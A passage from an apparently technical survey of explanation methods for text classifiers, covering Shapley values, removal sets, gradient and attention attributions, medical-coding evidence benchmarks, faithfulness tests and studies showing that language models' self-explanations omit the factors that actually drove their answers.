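A feature that is irrelevant to a decision can still have a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose a classifier flags messages that contain "bleeding" or "fainting", and each word appears independently in half of all messages. One message contains only "bleeding". That word is enough to guarantee the flag, and the absence of "fainting" does nothing to guarantee it, so the absence is irrelevant. If replacement values are drawn from other messages, the Shapley values for the decision are 3/8 for the presence of "bleeding" and −1/8 for the absence of "fainting". The second value is negative because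 the classifier flags three-quarters of all messages but only half of those without "fainting".

The main reply to all of these criticisms is that Shapley values and LIME were built to divide up a score, so the −1/8 is a correct answer to a different question. Fernández-Loría and colleagues concede that such methods "were not designed to explain system decisions". The reply works well against the example with values of 6, 6 and 10, where the mistake is to read attributions of a score as reasons for a decision. It is weaker for the loan, because those attributions were calculated for the decision and still didn't show whether the applicant had to change one feature or both. Removal sets have the opposite limitation, since they explain the decision but can be the same for different scores. At a threshold of 0.5, {chest} and {pain} are the removal sets for a message whether it scores 0.8 or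 0.9, so a nurse who wants to rank urgent messages still needs the scores.

### Minimal sets for neural text models

Newer studies look for removal sets in language models that process words in context. *CIDR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Martens and Provost had addressed the problem for text almost ten years earlier, although *CIDR* presents its method as the first to do so.

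CIDR works with pairs of words to capture interactions. It scores each pair using *integrated gradients*, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one. It then treats the search as a knapsack problem, packing in as many pairs as a limited capacity allows. The pairs left out form a candidate removal set. Because the right capacity is unknown, CIDR repeats the packing ten times with random variations and keeps the pairs that appear in enough of the candidate sets. The method needs gradients, so a hospital that can only send texts to a classifier and read its scores can't use it.

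Chen and colleagues tested CIDR on three language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and three collections of film reviews. They checked whether removing the whole set lowered the probability of the predicted class to 0.5 or less, and whether restoring any one pair raised it above 0.5 again. CIDR's sets passed both checks for 48% to 59% of the reviews, depending on the model and the collection. Sets made of the top words from six attribution methods, which were not designed for this task, passed for at most 42%. A program can run both checks before showing a set, so users need not see the ones that fail.

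Working with pairs also means that a "minimal" set can contain a word that has no effect on the decision. In the triage message at a threshold of 0.5, removing "pain" and "sweating" together changes the decision, and restoring both changes it back. The pair therefore passes both checks, although "sweating" has no effect and removing "pain" alone would have been enough.

Chen and colleagues did not compare CIDR with SEDC, which is still practical for short texts. If a review has 50 distinct words and the most promising branch leads to a three-word set, SEDC needs 147 runs of the classifier after the original one: 50 for single words, 49 for pairs and 48 for groups of three. That is far fewer than LIME's default of 5,000, although a long review with much redundant evidence would take many more.

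FRED, a method by Lopardo and colleagues, looks for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the classifier's average confidence by a chosen proportion, by default 15%. It creates about 3,000 variants of a text, in which each word has a 50% chance of being replaced. For each candidate set, it compares the average confidence over all variants with the average over those in which every word of the set is replaced. FRED considers sets of up to ten words, but all ten words of a given set are replaced in only about one variant in 1,024, so the estimate for a set of that size is based on about three texts.

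FRED can replace words with others of the same type but opposite sentiment, such as "awful" for "great". This shows the effect of reversing a word's meaning, which is usually larger than the effect of leaving the word out. Lopardo and colleagues demonstrate it on the review "poor drinks, decent food, great service", which a classifier had judged positive. FRED selected "decent" and "great" together to lower the average confidence by half. But it also lists similar reviews that the classifier judged negative, including "poor drinks decent food awful service" and "poor drinks bad food great service". Replacing only "great" with "awful", or only "decent" with "bad", was therefore enough to reverse the decision.

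## Highlighting the evidence in clinical notes

After a patient leaves hospital, a *medical coder* reads the records of the stay and assigns standard codes for the diagnoses and procedures, which the hospital needs for billing and statistics. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose ninth edition has about 14,000. The American version of the tenth has about 69,000 for diagnoses and another 82,000 for procedures. Classifiers can suggest codes, but the coder still has to find the passage that supports each one. In *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), inpatient charts average 19,372 *tokens* (words, word fragments and punctuation marks) and 11 codes, and a typical piece of evidence is two tokens long.

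An explanation can help by highlighting the tokens that led the classifier to assign a code. Methods that delete words and run the classifier again are slow on such long texts. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024), explaining a single record with LIME and KernelSHAP took about 45 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. People with access to the network itself have faster options.

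### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A neural network computes its score through a long chain of simple operations. Software can work backwards through this chain to find, for all inputs at once, the rate at which the score changes with each input. These rates make up the gradient. *Gradient times input* multiplies each rate by the input's value. The result estimates how far the score would fall if that input went to zero, assuming the rate stayed the same.

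To apply this to the triage classifier, we can treat the presence of each word as a number from 0 to 1. The gradient for "chest" is then 0.1 + 0.4·pain. In the message with all three words, the gradients are 0.5 for "chest", 0.6 for "pain" and 0.1 for "sweating". Multiplying them by the inputs changes nothing, because all three inputs are 1. These values also equal the drops in the triage score from removing one word at a time, because the score changes at a constant rate as one word goes from 1 to 0 and the others stay fixed.

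Neural networks often lack this property. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. When the feature is 1, the gradient is 0 and so is the attribution, although removing the feature would lower the score to 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced *Integrated Gradients* in 2017 to deal with such cases. The method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input:

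IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at b + α(x − b)] dα

Here *x* is the input, *b* is the baseline, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, f(x) − f(b). In the triage example, all three words go from 0 to 1 together. The gradient for "chest" rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5, averaging 0.3. The average gradient is 0.4 for "pain" and 0.1 for "sweating".

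These are the Shapley values, since both methods split a product of words equally among them. The match depends on the form of the formula. If the interaction were 0.4·chest²·pain, every message would keep its score, because 1² is 1 and 0² is 0, but the gradient methods would give different answers:

| Interaction in the formula | Method | chest | pain | sweating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4·chest·pain | Gradient times input | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
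| 0.4·chest·pain | Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.4·chest²·pain | Gradient times input | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.4·chest²·pain | Integrated Gradients | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Either | Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

With the squared term, "chest" overtakes "pain" under both gradient methods, even though the two classifiers give the same output for every message a patient could send. The attributions differ because gradients also depend on the scores of messages in which a word is only partly present, and such messages don't exist.

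In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. Bakumenko and colleagues, whose system predicts deaths in intensive care, use 20 steps for the vital signs. They start from a sequence of zeros, which their network treats as missing measurements. In the triage example, 20 equal steps that end at the full message give 0.31 for "chest" instead of 0.30, and more steps would reduce the error.

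A language model represents each token as a list of several hundred numbers, each with its own gradient. Edin and colleagues turn these into one attribution per token by multiplying each number by its gradient, squaring the products, adding them up and taking the square root. The result is never negative, so in "no sign of pneumonia" a highlight on "no" would not show whether the word raised or lowered the score for pneumonia. Combining the numbers this way also means that Integrated Gradients loses its guarantee about the total of the attributions.

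### Attention weights as highlights

During classification, some networks compute numbers that look like ready-made attributions. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach et al., 2018) presented CAML, a network that reads a clinical note and scores thousands of medical codes. It represents each position in the note as a list of numbers that summarizes the words around it. For each code, it gives every position a positive *attention weight*, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes the code's score from the weighted average of the lists. A position with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to this average, so it seems natural to highlight the positions with the largest weights.

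On average, 71% of the eight codes that CAML ranked highest for a note were correct. A physician who reviewed the highlighted text found that it explained the codes meaningfully. This is evidence that the highlights were plausible, but a physician can't tell by reading a passage whether the network relied on it.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights are a poor guide to what a network relies on. In the text classifiers they tested, the weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effects of leaving words out. For many texts, very different weights produced almost the same prediction.

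Sarah Wiegreffe, who had worked on CAML, and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one text at a time while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so no trained network had produced the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. A simpler model guided by these weights did worse than one guided by the original weights, which suggests that the original weights had captured something about the texts. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

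That last point is reasonable, since one decision can have many minimal removal sets, all of them correct. But anyone can check a removal set by deleting the words and running the classifier again. An attention weight of 0.3 does not imply any particular change in the score if the word is deleted.

Highlights are also harder to interpret in newer networks, because the list of numbers at one position can carry information from anywhere in the text. A large weight on a comma may mean that the network has stored information about a diagnosis there. Highlighting the comma then correctly shows which position the network's last step relied on, but it doesn't show the coder where in the text the information came from.

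### Models that select their evidence first

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) made the selection of evidence part of the model. One network selects some of the words in the text, called the *rationale*, and a second network predicts the class from those words alone. The two networks learn together, with penalties for wrong predictions and for rationales that are long or scattered through the text.

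In this design, the second network receives only the rationale, but the rationale may not contain the reasons for the prediction, because the first network processes the whole text. For the triage task, the first network could classify the whole message as urgent or not, then select "and" for urgent messages and "I" for the others. The second network would learn this code, and the predictions would be accurate while the rationales were useless. Even a sensible rationale doesn't explain why the first network selected it. To use this method, a hospital that already has a classifier would have to replace it, since the method doesn't explain existing models.

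Cheng and colleagues tried a milder form of training, keeping a network that reads the whole note but penalizing it when its attention weights differed from evidence that coders had marked. A more recent study, *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025), criticizes the field for relying mostly on attention and for having few methods that learn to produce rationales for codes. It uses a large language model to guide such learning.

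### How highlights compare with coders' evidence

Before MDACE, researchers had no public collection of notes in which professionals had marked the evidence for each code. Cheng and colleagues hired two teams of two coders to annotate intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. One team coded 302 inpatient stays and marked *sufficient* evidence, so they could stop once they had enough to justify a code, as in their normal work. The other team coded doctors' fees for 52 stays and tried to mark *all* the evidence.

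Coders don't always mark the same words. On three trial charts per team, their agreement was 0.53 for inpatient codes and 0.24 for fees, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.97 and 0.96 after they reviewed each other's work and a supervisor settled the remaining disputes. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which tests a system of several cooperating language models, cites the later figures as a strength of the data. But Cheng and colleagues found that the coders had disagreed at first partly because they marked the same or similar evidence in different places. A classifier may likewise be counted wrong for highlighting the second mention of "hypertension" instead of the first.

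The usual measure of overlap is the F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of highlighted tokens that the coders had marked, with *recall*, the share of marked tokens that the method highlighted. It reaches 100% only if both do. CAML's attention weights had an average F1 score of 21% on the inpatient discharge summaries, but one of its three training runs did far better than the other two. A newer network scored 36%, and 43% after training on marked evidence. The 43% rose to 57% when Cheng and colleagues counted matching tokens regardless of their position in the note, but this also counts accidental matches, such as "hr" for "hour" when the coder had marked "hr" for "heart rate".

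They also examined 50 pieces of evidence in detail. The network trained on marked evidence found 30 of the 33 single-token pieces exactly, but only 3 of the 17 longer ones. In "peptic ulcer disease", it highlighted only "peptic", though a coder could still use that highlight to find the right place. The human annotators left similar gaps, such as marking only "effusions" in "bilateral pleural effusions".

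Edin and colleagues used the same data to compare attention with other methods, which earlier studies of medical coding had rarely done. They trained a 131-million-parameter language model ten times, changing only the random starting point, and tested it on 61 discharge summaries. They also proposed *AttInGrad*, which multiplies each token's attention weight by its gradient-times-input value, so a token scores high only if both values are high.

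| Method | F1 score (average of ten runs) | Standard deviation between runs | Codes with no highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 31.6% | 1.2 | 9.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.9% | 3.2 | 5.2% |
| Attention | 36.6% | 5.3 | 21.1% |
| AttInGrad | 41.5% | 3.2 | 3.0% |
| Attention, after training on marked evidence | 42.2% | 3.7 | 13.5% |

Random highlights scored 0.4%, so every method in the table found a good deal of the evidence. Because LIME and KernelSHAP were slow, Edin and colleagues tried them on only one of the ten trained models. On that model, LIME scored 36.1%, close to attention's 38.3%, and KernelSHAP scored 21.5%. The theoretical advantage of Integrated Gradients over gradient times input did not show in the results, at least when judged by what coders had marked.

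Attention's large variation between runs seems to come partly from punctuation. Tokens without any letters or digits made up 32.2% of the text but only 5.8% of the marked evidence, and attention's F1 score was lowest in the runs where it gave these tokens the most weight. Edin and colleagues suspect that the model stores information from the surrounding text in these tokens. Training rewards correct codes regardless of where the model stores the information, so the location may differ between runs. When the researchers set these tokens' attributions to zero, attention's F1 score rose by about four points. AttInGrad still scored higher, so filtering out punctuation can't be its only advantage.

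Training on marked evidence raised the F1 score of attention by nearly six points but that of gradient times input only from 31.6% to 32.0%. If the model had learned to base its codes on better evidence, both scores should have improved. Edin and colleagues infer that the training mostly corrected the attention weights and did little to change what the model bases its codes on. A hospital could therefore pay for annotation and get highlights that look better to coders from a classifier that still relies on the same words.

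High overlap is not always desirable. If a model misses a diagnosis because the decisive phrase had too little effect on its output, a faithful explanation should not highlight that phrase. A method could score better on overlap by searching the note for the name of the disease, without using the model. AttInGrad's F1 score was 43.9% for codes that the model correctly assigned and 35.7% for codes that it missed. In separate tests that measured how masking tokens changed the model's output, masking AttInGrad's highest-ranked tokens had more effect than masking attention's.

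*The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) reports that training on marked evidence gives more exact matches and fewer empty highlights. It notes that even the method of Edin and colleagues, which trains without marked evidence, needs some to choose how high an attribution must be to count as a highlight. It recommends highlighting whole words, since a coder who sees only "pirin" may not recognize "aspirin". It also warns that researchers can't readily judge highlights outside the marked passages, because the coders may have left good evidence unmarked.

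*Complete Evidence Extraction with Model Ensembles* (2025) tries to find all the evidence by pooling the highlights of several models that differ only in their random starting point. The pooled highlights could help a coder who wants every relevant passage. They are weaker as an explanation, because a passage that influenced one model may have had no effect on the model that suggested the code.

### Language models that cite passages

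A large language model can write a code together with the passage that supports it, so it needs no separate method to produce a highlight. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) trains such a model on short evidence passages as well as whole documents and tests it on MDACE. More than 98% of the passages the model cited occurred word for word in the note. Most of the others had small changes, such as a corrected spelling or an expanded abbreviation.

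The citations had a hit rate of 74.5%, counting any overlap with a passage the coders had marked as a hit. Under a stricter standard, which requires the shared tokens to be more than half of all tokens in the two passages combined, the hit rate was 54.2%, up from 47.0% without training on short passages. These figures aren't comparable with the F1 scores above, because a partial overlap can count as a full hit. The study also used another language model, GPT-5.1, to match passages by meaning, which gave an F1 score of 71.9%.

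A medical coder who has to justify a bill may need only a genuine quotation that supports the code. That quotation does not show why the model chose the code. The model might have inferred diabetes from a prescription for insulin and then quoted the sentence that names the disease. The quotation would support the code, but deleting it from the note might not change the model's answer.

### BioCIE and the use of medical concepts

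A hospital that buys a classifier may have no access to its gradients or attention weights. In *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification*, Moradi and Samwald (2020) propose BioCIE, a method that needs only texts and the classes the black box assigned them. It avoids deleting words, a practice they criticize for producing meaningless texts.

BioCIE translates each text into concepts from the Unified Medical Language System, a database that combines more than 100 medical vocabularies. "NSCLC", for example, becomes "Non-Small Cell Lung Carcinoma", so different names for the same disease count as one feature. For each class, the software then looks for concepts and combinations of concepts with a high *confidence*. Moradi and Samwald's formula divides the frequency of a combination within the class by its frequency in all texts, which can give values above 1. But the values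 in their examples never exceed 1 and look more like the share that the black box put in the class, out of all texts with that combination.

To explain one prediction, BioCIE lists the high-confidence combinations that occur in the text. In one example, a black box classified a sentence as describing a treatment for a disease. BioCIE returned "Combination Chemotherapy" with a confidence of 1.0, "Small cell carcinoma of lung" with 0.96, and the two together with 1.0.

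Moradi and Samwald tested whether they could predict the black box's answer from such lists by adding up the confidences for each class and choosing the class with the highest total. They used three collections of biomedical sentences and articles, but no hospital notes. For BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, BioCIE's choice agreed with the model's on 89% to 93% of the texts, compared with 83% to 85% for LIME explanations of ten words. BioCIE needed 4 items on average to reach 80% agreement, while LIME needed 5.5.

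BioCIE finds associations across many texts and never changes the text it is explaining, so good agreement doesn't show that the listed concepts caused the predictions. If every sentence about chemotherapy in the collection also contained the word "survival", and the black box used only that word, BioCIE could still give "chemotherapy" a confidence of 1.0.

The method can also miss interactions, because it accepts a combination only if each part has a high confidence on its own. Suppose each triage word appears independently in half of all messages, and the confidence of a word or pair is the share of messages containing it that the classifier marks as urgent. At the 0.5 threshold, "chest" and "pain" together have a confidence of 1.0, but each word alone has 0.5. With a minimum confidence of 0.8, as in one of Moradi and Samwald's examples, the method would reject both words and therefore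 the pair, leaving the urgent message without an explanation.

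## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

An explanation can match every passage that a medical coder marked and still be wrong about the classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that this can do harm. For example, a judge might read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons that played no part in the model's prediction.

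### Why human judgement tests only plausibility

An explanation's agreement with a nurse's marks can't show whether it is faithful, because the marks depend on medical knowledge and not on the classifier. Suppose a nurse marks "chest" and "pain" as the evidence in the triage message, and an explanation highlights the same two words. Those highlights explain the score from the clinic's classifier well. If the clinic instead used a classifier that reacted only to "sweating", the nurse would still mark "chest" and "pain", and the same highlights would still match the nurse's marks even though they would be wrong.

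Asking people to rate explanations has the same weakness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. They also reject testing faithfulness against evidence marked by people, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show the bad evidence the model used.

Explanations can help people work better without being true to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn from the highlights which predictions to trust, but they would learn nothing about why the classifier made them.

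Some models select a few words and classify the text from those words alone. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, consider such explanations faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg treat any such claim as something to test. For example, the network that selects the words can pass on "and" for urgent messages and "I" for the others, which signals the label to the classifier without showing why the selecting network chose it.

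A test of faithfulness must compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. One standard that Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature is that a method should give the same explanation for any two models that make the same predictions. Integrated Gradients fails this standard on the triage classifier, where squaring "chest" changed the attributions but not the score of any message. But the standard assumes that models with the same predictions reach them in the same way. Two hospital models could give every real patient the same risk even if one uses the temperature column in Celsius and the other uses the one in Fahrenheit, and faithful explanations of them would then name different columns.

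Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or inputs, rather than label it faithful or unfaithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and also requires that a check be able to refute the explanation. For example, a method fails such a check if its explanations stay the same after researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers.

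### Deleting the highlighted words

ERASER is a benchmark made up of seven collections of texts in which people have marked the evidence for the correct answer. One collection contains reports of clinical trials, from which a model has to infer whether a treatment changed an outcome. DeYoung and colleagues measure plausibility by the overlap with the marked evidence. For faithfulness, they use two measures that depend only on the model:

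comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here *x* is the text, *r* is the set of highlighted words, and *m* is the model's score for the class it predicted for the whole text. High comprehensiveness means the score falls a lot when the highlighted words are removed. A lower sufficiency value is better, because it means the highlighted words alone produce almost the original score.

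The triage message with all three words scores 0.9. If an explanation highlights "chest" and "pain", deleting both leaves "sweating", which scores 0.2, so comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Keeping only those two words gives 0.8, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Other highlights give these results:

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
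| chest, pain | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| pain, sweating | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| chest, sweating | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| pain | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| chest, pain, sweating | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Comprehensiveness alone doesn't distinguish the first two rows, because deleting "pain" removes the interaction whichever other word is deleted with it. Sufficiency shows that "sweating" is a poor substitute for "chest". The last row has the best values on both measures, although highlighting the whole message explains nothing. The measures are therefore useful only for comparing highlights of about the same length.

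A more serious problem is that many explanation methods, like the tests, work by deleting words. Leave-one-out ranks each word by how much the classifier's score drops when that word is deleted, and comprehensiveness measures the same drop for the words a method highlights. If each method may highlight only one word, no method can beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness, whatever the classifier. Its success would not be evidence that its explanations are true to the model, because the explanation and the test are the same calculation.

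When the test deletes several words, no method is certain to win in advance, but the test still favours methods that resemble it. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, propose HEDGE, which scores a word or phrase by the classifier's output when placeholders replace the rest of the text. They then delete each method's top-scored words and measure the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. On short film-review sentences classified by the language model BERT, the fall was 0.479 for HEDGE, 0.464 for leave-one-out and 0.134 for LIME. These figures are good evidence about which words BERT's output depends on when words are missing, but weaker evidence that one method describes how BERT processes a complete sentence better than another does.

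The explanation and the test can also share an error. If deleting a word produces text unlike the training data, the classifier's odd output affects both the attribution and the test of it.

### Shortcuts planted in the training text

Researchers can also build a classifier whose reasons they already know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting a *shortcut*, a simple rule that predicts the class, in the training data. They used short sentences from film reviews, full-length film reviews, and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted invented words into the copies at random positions, and set each copy's class by those words alone. The copies made each collection 20% larger.

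They planted three kinds of shortcut, each in a separate experiment. In the simplest, a single invented word determined the class. In the *context* version, that word determined the class only if a second invented word was also present. In the *ordered pair*, the class depended on which of two invented words came first. For the two-word shortcuts, they also added single invented words to ordinary texts without changing the class, so that the model could not rely on one word alone.

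Tests on new texts containing a shortcut showed that the models had learned the rule. They classified at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing, so the planted words must have made the difference. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models had also learned the real task.

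Bastings and colleagues then counted how many of the planted words appeared in each method's top two, or as its top word for the simplest shortcut. The table shows the percentages for the short film-review sentences. The LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes a text one word at a time. "Gradient length" is the square root of the sum of a word's squared gradients, without multiplying by the input.

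| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 95 | 50 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Gradient times input | 100 | 76 | 92 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 100 | 72 | 83 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 100 | 84 | 85 | 98 | 88 | 77 |

Gradient length is the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. For the LSTM, gradient times input finds the single word every time and does best on the ordered pair, but LIME does better when the second word supplies the context. Testing the methods only on single words would have revealed little about how they perform on pairs. On full-length reviews, gradient times input still finds the LSTM's single word every time, but its result for the context shortcut drops to 35%.

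Details of the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient's components instead of taking the gradient's length, the result for BERT fell to between 34% and 46% across all collections and shortcuts. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, replacing the zero baseline with a mask token raised the result for the ordered pair from 31% to 71%, while a padding token lowered it to 14%. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

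A review's own words sometimes support the same class as the shortcut, so the model might be using both. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with shortcuts that contradicted the original class and got very similar results. A more important limit is that the planted rules were much cleaner than real ones, because the invented words did not occur in the original texts and the rules had no exceptions. A method that misses such a rule is unlikely to be reliable for subtler ones, but one that finds it may still miss a weak association spread over many ordinary words. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once, so the results don't show how much the ranking would vary between training runs.

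LIME came second on BERT in this test, but Chen, Zheng and Ji had found that it did much worse than leave-one-out with BERT on the same collection of sentences. The two teams set up LIME differently and trained different copies of BERT, so both results can be right, and neither is enough to judge LIME in general.

### When methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues found that four methods disagreed about the word "eastwood" when explaining the same model's prediction for one film-review sentence. Gradient length gave the word the highest importance, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with good reviews could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

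Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies about disagreements between explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Most were concerned when methods differed on which features ranked highest, the order of those features, or whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the numbers assigned to features could not be compared between methods.

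Krishna and colleagues defined measures for these concerns. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* counts only those in the same position. For the triage classifier with "chest" squared, Integrated Gradients ranks "chest" above "pain", and Shapley values reverse the order. For the top two words, feature agreement is therefore 100% and rank agreement is 0%.

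They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The participants came from a small group who already worked with these tools. Doctors might respond differently, but they usually have less opportunity to learn how each method computes its numbers.

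Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. When two words duplicate each other, for example, leave-one-out can rank a minor word above both, while Shapley values can put the duplicates at the top. Both rankings can be correct because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a single word from the full text, while Shapley values average a word's effect over different subsets of the other words. A user has to decide which of these matters before choosing a method, rather than defaulting to a favourite.

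*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training a model partly so that explanation methods agree about its predictions, with a setting that controls how much agreement counts. Users could then see fewer contradictory explanations. But two methods that agree can both be unfaithful to the model, for example because they share an unsuitable baseline, so faithfulness would still need a separate test.

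### What an attribution can't reveal about small changes

People often take a positive attribution for blood pressure to mean that a lower blood pressure would reduce the patient's risk score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference is unreliable for every method that is both complete and linear, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, so that its attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

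Two models can behave differently and still give a feature the same attribution, even when it is their only feature. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 80, the baseline is 60, and both models give a risk of 0.1 at 60 and 0.3 at 80. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.2, the difference in risk, for both models. In the first model, the risk rises steadily from 60 upwards. In the second, it climbs to 0.4 at 75 and then falls, so at 80 a slightly higher heart rate lowers the risk. A doctor who knows only that the attribution is 0.2 can't tell whether a slightly higher heart rate would raise or lower the predicted risk.

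Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for whatever behaviour the user wants to distinguish. For any behaviour of the model near the patient's value, and any attribution, they can construct a model that has both. They express the consequence as a limit on every rule for choosing between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises here" and "the score falls here", from the attribution alone:

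specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

*Specificity* is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of choosing the second when it is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis in question. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit, so no rule can do better than guessing in this worst-case sense.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to behave one way near the patient and almost any way further off. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this last condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal the direction of each effect. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to features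 with more than a few distinct values. The theorem does not cover the triage classifier, because a word that is either present or absent has only two values.

A worst-case result might matter little in practice if ordinary training rarely produced such models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small neural networks on five data tables and three image collections. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the attributions showed which direction of change raised the output and whether the feature had an unusually large effect. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better but failed in many other cases. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

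The attributions can still be a correct way to divide up the score, but these problems limit what a reader can infer from them. The gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change to an input. To see the effect of a larger change, the user can enter the new value and rerun the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many times the model must be run to find out whether a feature matters, assuming the output never changes faster than the input. If a user wants to detect whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, the formula implies that five runs at random values will detect such an effect at least 92% of the time. For ten features varied together, about 20,000 runs are needed. A doctor who asks about one laboratory value therefore needs only a few runs, and the result is easier to interpret than a Shapley value.

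### Asking a language model for its reasons

A large language model can explain its own answer to a question, and the explanation is often fluent enough to be plausible. But it is more text from the same model, not a record of the calculation that produced the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman in 70% of trials, although she now had the other candidate's age and skills. The explanations mentioned skills and age but never gender.

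Matton and colleagues developed this kind of comparison into a general test. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's vital signs, and rewrites the question with one concept removed or changed. The model under test then answers each version 50 times. A concept's *causal effect* is how much the distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes. Its *implied effect* is the share of the model's explanations that present it as an influence on the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects over all concepts, so it is high if the explanations tend to mention the concepts that affect the answer and leave out those that don't. The test needs only the model's output, and its rewritten questions look more natural than a text with missing words.

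They applied it to 30 questions about hypothetical patients from a medical licensing examination. Here they only removed information, because a small change to a clinical measurement would be hard to interpret. The scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few questions, this ranking is uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 0.18 to 0.77 and overlaps heavily with the other two.

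One question described a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure and pulse were low. In hospital she was alert and oriented, insisted she was not underweight, and refused further fluids and meals. The models had to choose the best long-term treatment.

| Information | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: causal effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: mentioned | GPT-4o: causal effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
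|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% | 0.02 | 44% |

Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental status, although removing it changed the answers more than removing any other concept. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects. A doctor could easily find those reasons convincing, since both are relevant to her care.

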